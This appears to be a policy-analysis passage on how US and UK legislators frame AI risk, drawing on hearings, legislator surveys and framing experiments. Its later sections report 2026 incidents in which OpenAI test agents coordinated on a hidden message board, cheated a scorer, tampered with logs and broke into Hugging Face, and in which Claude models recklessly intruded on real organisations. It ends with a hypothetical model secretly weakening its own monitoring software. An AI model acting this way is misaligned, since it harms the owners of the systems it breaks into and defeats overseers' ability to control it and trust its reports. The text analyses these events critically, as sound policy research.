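In September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI through the subcommittee he chaired, which covered disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. He told Altman that he would look into both the hack and allegations about the "existential risk" of new AI products, according to CyberScoop. This is a good example of venue choice, since Hawley took the issue to a subcommittee he controlled, even though few people would look for AI policy there.

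LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was very concerned about cyberattacks by agents. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of the agents, and companies that make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Three of his witnesses had focused on misaligned goals, but Hawley's own framing was closer to product liability.

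Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were planning the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. As Stone's theory would predict, Hawley treated misalignment as recklessness. He also had a practical reason to do so, since legislators know how to write a liability law, while Hobbhahn admitted that researchers had no reliable way to monitor models whose reasoning people can't read.

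Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, talked about AI-powered fraud and harm to children, and asked about incident reporting. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were not enough. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal asked for support for the Risk Evaluation Act, the bill closest to what Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo had described.

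At least four senators brought up China. Rick Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason, so this was not only a Republican concern. An ordinary misuse framing would cast China as the culprit, but these senators mainly cited it as a reason not to slow down, whatever the danger.

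Kokotajlo answered that pacing American development could also slow China's. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the premise instead. He doubted that a government with tight restrictions on the internet and social media would "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in its own economy. He had a point, since a misaligned agent threatens its owner as well as the owner's rivals. But China's censorship shows only that its leaders like to be in control. They might still tolerate risky experiments in a laboratory if they thought they were losing the race.

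## Surveys of legislators and experiments on framing

Legislators at a hearing speak in front of voters, donors and party colleagues, so what they say about AI may differ from what they believe. A senator who cites China as a reason not to slow down may be worried about China, or may have found it a safe thing to say. More than 70 MPs and peers signed ControlAI's letter on superintelligence, which also shows only what they would support in public. It doesn't show how worried each signer was, or how many colleagues agreed but declined to sign. Confidential interviews and surveys come closer to private beliefs, but an experiment is needed to show whether a framing changes anyone's mind.

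### Confidential interviews in Congress

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, reports 23 interviews with a total of 25 people, who were members of Congress or current or former staff. Most interviews took between half an hour and an hour, and the researchers promised not to name anyone. They chose people for their seniority and experience in AI policy, so this group knew far more about AI than a typical congressional office does. The researchers do not say how many of the 25 were members, or how many held each view.

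The researchers' themes from these interviews are more about whether to regulate AI than which danger to regulate. Interviewees often described regulation as a trade-off between safety and innovation, and few felt much urgency. One staffer said Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem" and was "mostly in a watching position" on AI. This fits the prediction that misalignment gets little attention until a focusing event, although the staffer was talking about AI in general. The paper came out 17 months before the Hugging Face breach, so hindsight did not shape the answer.

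The interviews also give some evidence of anticipated reactions, in which legislators propose only what they expect powerful groups to accept. A House staffer found it hard to believe that an AI bill could reach the floor without feedback or approval from the industry. If that is right, companies seldom need to defeat a bill in a vote. But the staffer described a general expectation and did not name any misalignment clause that someone had dropped.

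People in Congress thought inaction suited technology companies. People in the industry, in a parallel set of 23 interviews, mostly agreed that regulation was necessary and complained about uncertainty and conflicting state rules. Both groups may have been sincere, since a company can want one national rule and still prefer no rule to a strict one. Most of the industry interviewees wanted rules for particular uses of AI, as IBM did at the 2023 Senate hearing. One of them recalled senators who had wanted to regulate the algorithms themselves, and attributed this to "the fear and the hype".

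Paulo Carvão, the first author, is a former IBM executive, which could have influenced the paper's proposal for a partnership between government and industry. His background is less likely to explain the quotations about corporate influence, which are unflattering to companies.

Carvão and colleagues also note that Republicans had begun to avoid the word "safety" and preferred "guardrails". Answers to a survey question about "AI safety" may therefore partly reflect how people react to the word "safety".

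### Surveys of state and local officials

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 (about 2%) took part. They resembled state legislators as a whole in gender and experience, but more of them were Republicans (65%, compared with 54%). They may still have been unusually interested in AI, because most people ignore surveys on subjects they don't care about.

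Of the legislators surveyed, 96% supported the careful management of AI. This result is not very informative, because few people would oppose careful management. In a more informative question, legislators chose between two statements. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and any social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address". The second was that those risks were "a major concern". Overall, 73% chose the second statement, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

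The parties differed more on remedies. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred softer oversight. Agreement that AI is risky therefore does not reliably predict how legislators will vote on a bill. The phrase "social and ethical risks" is also too broad to show how legislators framed the risk, since one may have been thinking of deepfakes and another of biased hiring software.

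*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. A total of 524 officials completed the survey in 2022, and a separate sample of 504 completed it in 2023, so the results cannot show whether individual officials changed their minds. Local officials do not write state or national laws, but they can influence them. Seattle's guidelines on AI, for example, helped shape Washington state law.

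The officials described how they expected AI to affect their community and the country between 2025 and 2050. The table lists the negative effects that a majority expected, with the two years combined.

| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data privacy and security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| A higher chance of war between great powers | 56% |
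| Weaker American democracy | 53% |

None of the 17 effects on the questionnaire involved an AI system pursuing its own goals or escaping control, so the survey cannot show whether local officials worried about misalignment. The answers are also hard to sort by framing. Misinformation can come from deliberate misuse or from a chatbot that makes things up without anyone intending harm. Some officials who expected more surveillance may not have thought it was bad, since the question asked only whether it would increase.

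Of the officials asked, 72% thought the country would benefit from rules to ensure that "deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair". This wording fits the accident framing and leaves out models that a company uses internally. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies in this part of the survey, so the figure is based on about 340 answers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in expectations of any specific effect, such as surveillance or job losses. Officials seem to have become more uneasy about AI without a much clearer idea of what would go wrong. More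 than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

The rise in support for regulation also suggests that a new product can change opinion without a disaster, although the researchers cannot rule out other causes.

### Why legislative history cannot isolate a framing

In 2019 Idaho regulated software that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to Jacobson and colleagues, the bill's supporters first warned of racial bias, which opponents called speculative or denied. The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised transparency, saying that at a minimum people needed to see inside the "black box". The bill had only narrowly got out of committee, but the legislature passed it unanimously.

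The bill had changed along with its framing. Legislators had removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, so they voted on a weaker bill than the original. Opponents may have accepted the argument about transparency, or they may have just liked the amendment. Telling these explanations apart would require presenting the same bill in different ways to similar legislators.

### An experiment on state legislators

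In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, an experiment they report in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. They sent each office one of six emails, or about 1,200 offices per email. They assigned the emails at random, so the groups should have been similar in everything else.

Each email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, just some background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe two of the stories in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

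An office counted as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The shorter 2024 account gives 30% for stories. The researchers conclude that stories worked as well as expert information. The ethical and competitive framings also worked as well as each other, among both Democrats and Republicans.

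These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14, not 44. The links may also explain part of the increase. The control email linked to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet, which most people would probably find more interesting.

Opening a link is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. A junior staffer may have clicked, and the legislator may never have heard of the email. An opponent of regulation might open a story about wrongful arrest to prepare a reply. Clicking is also quick and private, whereas a vote is public and may anger party leaders, donors or a large employer. The experiment measures attention, which matters for agenda-setting, but two framings that attract equal attention could still lead to very different laws.

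The experiment also did not compare misuse, accident and misalignment. The Williams story is closest to an accident, since nobody intended to arrest the wrong man, and competition with China is mostly a reason to develop AI faster. The result is some evidence against the idea that legislators care only about economic growth and foreign rivals. In Daniel Schiff's earlier study of federal strategy documents, innovation dominated far more often than ethics did, but state legislators were apparently interested in both when someone sent them the material.

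Offices were more likely to engage if their state had little experience of AI legislation or their legislature was better resourced. A state legislature with few staff and no experience of AI may need information most but have no one with time to read it.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports a similar finding from five randomised trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The researchers sent fact sheets with or without a personal story to lawmakers who had already shown an interest in the issue. For AI, personal stories could draw more attention to misuse and accidents, which have identifiable victims such as Williams, than to misalignment.

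Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment within their survey. Before asking about AI's effect up to 2100, they told a random group of officials to think about children born in their community, some of whom might live until then. Advocates often appeal to future generations in this way. The prompt moved answers by 0.12 towards the positive end of a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), which was not statistically significant. It clearly did not make officials much more pessimistic. But the prompt did not mention any danger from AI, and a message that did might have had a different effect.

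### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that framings of AI risk compete for attention, and that focusing on extreme risks draws it away from people whom AI already harms. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, made this case in December 2023 at the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she listed existing harms such as racially biased medical care, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She wrote that hypothetical threats were unprovable and unfalsifiable, and "should not distract Congress" from dealing with these harms.

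She contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what the bombs did to people and cities, but nobody had comparable evidence about AI. The Hugging Face breach has since weakened this part of her argument, but only partly, because the breach was very far from an extinction.

Haven argued that laws against present harms would also prepare the country for future ones, because they would establish testing, reporting and the option not to use a system at all. She did not ask senators to ignore doomsday scenarios. Her argument is partly right, because an agency that can inspect a hiring algorithm has staff, legal powers and experience that it could use on a more dangerous model. But a test for racial bias will not reveal whether a model hides its abilities from its developer, so misalignment would still need its own rules.

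*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument on 10,800 members of the public in three online survey experiments. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants also worried more about these immediate harms than about extinction. A sample of this size would probably have revealed a large distraction effect. The researchers also did not seem inclined to favour extreme warnings. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Emma Hoes calling such warnings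 "sci-fi doom", and points out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

However, reading a few headlines in a survey is not the same as following years of news coverage. The University of Zurich reports that Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones, which leaves open that it sometimes does. The experiments also tested the public, who can tick "very concerned" for every risk on a list, while a committee chair with one free afternoon for a hearing has to choose, so the results do not settle how legislatures use scarce time.

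Time that senators spend on rogue agents leaves less for problems such as medical bias. But a hearing on an extreme risk can also draw attention to ordinary ones, as when Ashley Moody used the "Rogue AI" hearing to raise fraud and harm to children. In 2025 California enacted both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within weeks of each other. The legislature evidently had time for both, although nobody knows what else it might have passed without SB 53. To test the effect properly, researchers would need to check whether committees that take up loss of control then hold fewer hearings on bias or fraud than similar committees that do not.

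Extreme warnings could also fail simply because they don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to grasp exponential growth or to see how the danger relates to their own lives. Drawing partly on a test with 1,063 respondents, they recommend messages about jobs, relationships and mental health.

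This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a message can raise concern about extinction without leading anyone to contact a legislator. But Trippenbach and colleagues study how to mobilise the public, so their findings may not apply to persuading legislators. A law also needs a remedy that fits the danger. If voters demand action on jobs, legislators may respond with retraining programmes, which would do nothing about an AI system that resists shutdown.

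### What a direct comparison would need

None of the experiments above compares misuse, accident and misalignment directly. Such an experiment would have to vary only the cause. For example, different versions of a briefing could attribute the burst water main to an extortionist, a missing maintenance record or a badly trained agent. If the versions differed in the number of victims, or if only one mentioned extinction, legislators might be reacting to the size of the harm rather than its cause.

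A framing experiment would produce more useful results if it used a real bill. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" proposal would work, since researchers could truthfully present it as a remedy for misuse, accident or misalignment. A control group would receive only a summary of the bill.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) shows that experiments with real bills are possible. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer explains that he worked for a caucus in a southern state and met about 75 legislators. He prepared research briefings on 16 pending bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare each legislator's positions on the bills they were briefed on with their positions on the other bills, which makes a small group more informative.

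The experiment should measure private opinion and public behaviour separately. Researchers could ask legislators in confidence whether they support the bill, then check the public record to see who co-sponsored it. They could also ask which remedy legislators prefer, since Stone's theory predicts that the version with a criminal will increase support for punishment. To test the distraction argument, they could ask each legislator to divide ten hours of committee time among fraud, biased hiring software, chatbots that harm children and loss of control. As in a real committee, more hours for one problem would mean fewer for another.

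An experiment on framing would need a much larger sample than the 2021 survey of state legislators. If 129 people were split evenly into three groups of 43, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. With as many participants as in the two surveys of local officials, they could detect differences of about 11 points, but might still miss a modest effect of framing.

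Legislators also talk to each other, so those who heard about the extortionist might discuss it with those who heard about the badly trained agent. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone in a state the same version, but there are only 50 states, and they differ in many other ways. An experiment that begins now also can't show how legislators would have reacted before the Hugging Face breach. Researchers should at least ask participants what they already know about the breach, because a story about an agent with the wrong goal may be more persuasive to someone who has heard of a real one.

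## What the incidents of 2026 changed

The Hugging Face breach tested how legislators respond to misalignment, but its effect is hard to isolate because several other events that year also pushed AI up the agenda.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| 10–12 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
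| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their findings |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon announces that he has left Anthropic |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident and changes its explanation |
| 14 September | Congress returns from recess |
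| 3 November | Midterm elections |

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, before the model had hurt anyone, so the restriction lacks the visible harm in Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The obvious worry was that criminals could misuse such a model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do at their best, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of what followed.

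The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. Two weeks later, an agent used the same server to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know that agents were using the server as a message board. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

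Liu reports that Chris Painter of METR told the Senate OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives the same figures for the message board and the attack, but puts the number launched at "tens of thousands". The share of agents that joined the attack was therefore about 7% on Painter's figures and smaller on Axios'.

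The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026) added in late July that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the breach. They also broke into a research cluster at OpenAI, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) mentions later findings by six research groups that the agents had passed messages through at least ten more websites. The intrusion was serious, but the published accounts describe damage to companies' systems and no injuries.

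In July, OpenAI believed that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers. By August, it had found that most of them already had the answers they needed from cheating, and had carried out the breach in case the automated scorer also checked how they had got them. Some had read about such a check online. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include one, so the breach did not improve their scores. The agents also persisted with exercises that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the 898 exercises, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the breach.

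Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour, spending six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a short summary of their report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every exercise, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it and tried to tamper with logs. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators concluded that the attack grew out of this work and that its main aim seemed to be understanding the scorer.

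OpenAI did not pay the investigators, though it gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files in only six days, and depended on OpenAI for the evidence. But the two reports agree on the main point, that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the breach: cheating for reward, persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

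### What people called it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public account of the breach, describes it as an attack by an unknown criminal. It refers to "the attacker" and says that the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had carried out the breach, but it assumed that someone had sent them, perhaps using a commercial model with its safeguards removed. For five days, misuse was the natural explanation. OpenAI had the evidence against it, just as the developer would have the evidence of a badly chosen reward at the water utility.

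On 21 July OpenAI called the breach a "security incident during model evaluation", which suggests a testing failure. On 22 July, Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported the same disclosure as a case of rogue AI. On 23 July, the headline in an insurance trade publication, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), presented it as an accident. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written by security officers, described it as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, which suggests a crime that no person committed.

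By late August OpenAI itself was calling the agents' actions misaligned and the episode a "warning shot". Others still blamed the company. Josh Hawley called its test "reckless". On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, in a suit that treats the company much like a hacker. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

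Hugging Face's first reading was reasonable at the time but wrong about the culprit. Legislators could accurately use the accident label, the misalignment label or both, since better isolation would have stopped the agents and better training might have kept them from trying to get out.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three cases where Claude models had broken into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

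In the most damaging case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site for Python programmers. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and in late July Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

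Anthropic at first concluded that these cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had done what the test asked while falsely believing they were in a simulation. On 9 September, after searching about 481 million transcripts, it reported a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew that explanation. It said the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing in the simulation despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. It now classed both behaviours as misalignment.

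The new interpretation is based partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely affected its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

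Anthropic's admission that its models were misaligned is fairly credible, because a company has little to gain from saying so when it could blame a contractor's settings. However, Anthropic also supports slowing the development of the most capable models, and evidence of misalignment strengthens the case for that. The word "misaligned" describes these incidents only loosely. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, and the models did not try to hide what they had done, but they went much too far to complete the task. Legislators who read only what was published through July would have reason to regulate how companies isolate their tests, but not how they train their models.

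### Jacob Coxon's warning

The largest reaction in Congress followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic and had worked at OpenAI before that. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reports.

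Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026) found that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included statements from members who seldom say much about AI. That Saturday, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours.

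When Congress returned two days later, its leaders disagreed about whether to act. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators, while House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race to China. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senators had a private briefing scheduled for 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators. The House had four working days left before the elections.

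### Congress before and after

The table compares dated records from before and after OpenAI's disclosure. It leaves out members' remarks, which are harder to count.

| Record | Before 21 July 2026 | From 21 July to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal proposals on frontier models | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act; draft of the Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act; Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban; MONITOR Act; draft of the SAFE AI Act |
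| Examples of hearing titles | "Winning the AI Race"; "Less Hype, More Help" | "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" |
| Congressional caucus on AI safety | None | AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |
| Federal law on loss of control | None | None |

There were clearly more proposals after the breach, but it cannot have inspired all of them. The FRONTIER Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its date alone would wrongly suggest that it was a response. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it came from the Great American AI Act, which dates from June.

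Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and there is a stronger case that theirs was a response to the breach. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says they introduced it in light of the breach. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party, so they may already have had the idea and used the breach to advance it, as John Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. By mid-September the Republican senator John Kennedy was planning his own bill to require a shutdown mechanism.

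The hearing titles are weaker evidence, because they come from committees with different responsibilities. On 11 June, for example, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) heard about lost jobs, a tax on AI, and chip sales to China. A banking committee might well have discussed the same subjects in October.

The evidence of how members' statements changed is mostly impressionistic. Journalists described a panic, but nobody published a systematic count of what members said before and after. Members who were unimpressed also had less reason to post. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Fear of AI was not new in Congress either, as the House roundtable in April had shown.

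Misuse remained prominent after the breach. Schumer's proposed briefing was to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and Chinese access to advanced chips as well as testing. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump on 24 September to ask for cooperation with China on testing and incident reporting, but also for consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Days after Coxon warned about AI escaping human control, Senator Ted Cruz described the bill he was negotiating as one about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reports, though weapons may simply have been the part of the problem his colleagues could agree on. The incidents seem to have added misalignment to the agenda without displacing misuse.

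### Other explanations

Coxon's resignation is another possible explanation, besides the breach, for what happened in September. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a claim by people familiar with the negotiations that the resignation largely motivated Cruz's bill with Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. But Thune was already working on the legislation in July and told Reuters he had been for some time, so the resignation did not start the work, though it may have sped it up.

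The breach probably made Coxon's warning more persuasive, since staff had warned about their companies before without getting the same response. The recess also delayed the reaction to the breach itself. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, Lori Trahan called for hearings "when Congress returns", according to CFO Dive. Some of the response to the July incidents may therefore have come at the same time as the response to Coxon.

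The midterms gave politicians another reason to talk about AI. Representative Bill Foster said it was often the top issue for the voters he met. Democrats could also blame the Republican majority for doing nothing. But the elections took members away from Washington just when interest was highest, so they probably led to more statements but less legislation. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) concluded in late September that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the vote, a fairly toothless one about electricity costs.

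Britain is a useful check on both explanations because it had no midterms. The Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the escaped agents four days before Coxon resigned, and Alex Sobel introduced his superintelligence bill on the day of the resignation, too soon to be a reaction to it. But the campaign group ControlAI had been lobbying MPs for months, so the comparison does not rule out advocacy.

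In the United States, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish the details of its voluntary security reviews for new models. Advocates had given legislators much the same warnings about AI for years, so their work does not explain well why a sudden change came in the summer of 2026. But it does help explain why legislators had proposals to draw on.

OpenAI's own campaign is harder to assess. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that the company would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and the company emailed congressional offices the same day urging them to act. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this. The timing suggests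 that OpenAI was responding to Coxon or to the breach, and a company that expects regulation also has good reason to help write it. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them.

The campaign came too late to explain the July bills. It is also some evidence against the view that industry opposition was the only obstacle to AI legislation, since Congress still did not pass a law after the heads of three leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Companies can support regulation in general while resisting every actual bill, but Johnson and Trump had their own objections.

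### Deepfakes and chatbots

Two earlier kinds of harm led to more familiar responses. Sexual deepfakes had been spreading for more than seven years when Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and fake images of Taylor Swift had caused an international outcry the year before. The victims were easy to sympathise with, someone had plainly wronged them, and Congress created a criminal offence. When parents blamed companion chatbots for their children's deaths, legislators turned to product safety. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Hawley said the AI LEAD Act would let parents sue when AI products harm their children. California wrote rules for chatbot operators. Both harms kept producing new victims, unlike the Hugging Face breach. Congress also took so long to pass the deepfake law that a few months without a law on rogue agents is little evidence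 that it has lost interest.

### What one sequence can show

The order of events shows that the breach did not produce most of the FRONTIER Act and that Coxon did not start Thune's negotiations. Sponsors' stated reasons are some evidence of influence, although a politician may cite whatever is in the news to promote an old idea.

The sequence cannot show what Congress would have done without the breach. Attention might have risen anyway, because models were getting better at hacking, employees were already worried, and an election was coming. The sequence also cannot separate the effect of the misalignment from the drama of the first autonomous hack on this scale. Congress might have held just as many hearings if a criminal had used 700 agents to break into Hugging Face. A better test would compare several incidents of similar size with different causes, but there have been too few.

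In mid-September, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, explained to the Associated Press why nothing would pass: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." He evidently did not count the breach or the warnings as such a moment.

### Attention in December

Legislators' interest in AI risk continued after the elections. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The founders cited the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents and listed "catastrophic misuse" alongside "loss of control over advanced systems". Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The next day, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described AI as one of the party's concerns.

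The attention has lasted about four and a half months, which is too short to test Anthony Downs' theory that alarm gives way to boredom. The change of majority in January also gives members a reason to announce plans, whatever they think of AI. So far the main new body in Congress is a caucus, which can organise briefings but cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the House.

Several Democrats want something stronger. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint committee of both chambers like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Foster and Lieu want a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Some members dislike that idea because the committee might take work from committees they already sit on. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supports a select committee,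 because it could learn about AI so that other members' staff would not have to.

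## What each framing leaves unregulated

Attention from Congress helps only if the resulting law covers the danger. One way to see what each framing leaves out is to write the simplest law it would produce and apply all of these laws to the same cases.

### Three model laws and four cases

Real bills often mix framings, so these model laws are simplified versions of texts that legislatures have passed or considered.

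- The misuse law makes it a crime to use an AI system to cause serious harm on purpose. It also requires developers to check who their customers are, block requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and protect their models from theft.
- The accident law requires companies to test an AI system before they sell it or use it for important decisions. Anyone whom a defective system harms can sue for damages.
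- The loss-of-control law applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before a developer uses such a model internally, outside evaluators test it for deception, resistance to shutdown and dangerous abilities such as hacking. The developer must then monitor the model, report any escape even if nobody gets hurt, and stop using a model that fails the tests.

In the first of the four cases, a chemistry graduate uses a commercial model to help build a weapon. In another, a hiring tool rejects qualified women because it learned from a company's past decisions. A third, the Hugging Face intrusion, is the only real case. In the last, a developer uses a misaligned model only inside the company, where it writes code for its successor and secretly weakens the software that monitors it.

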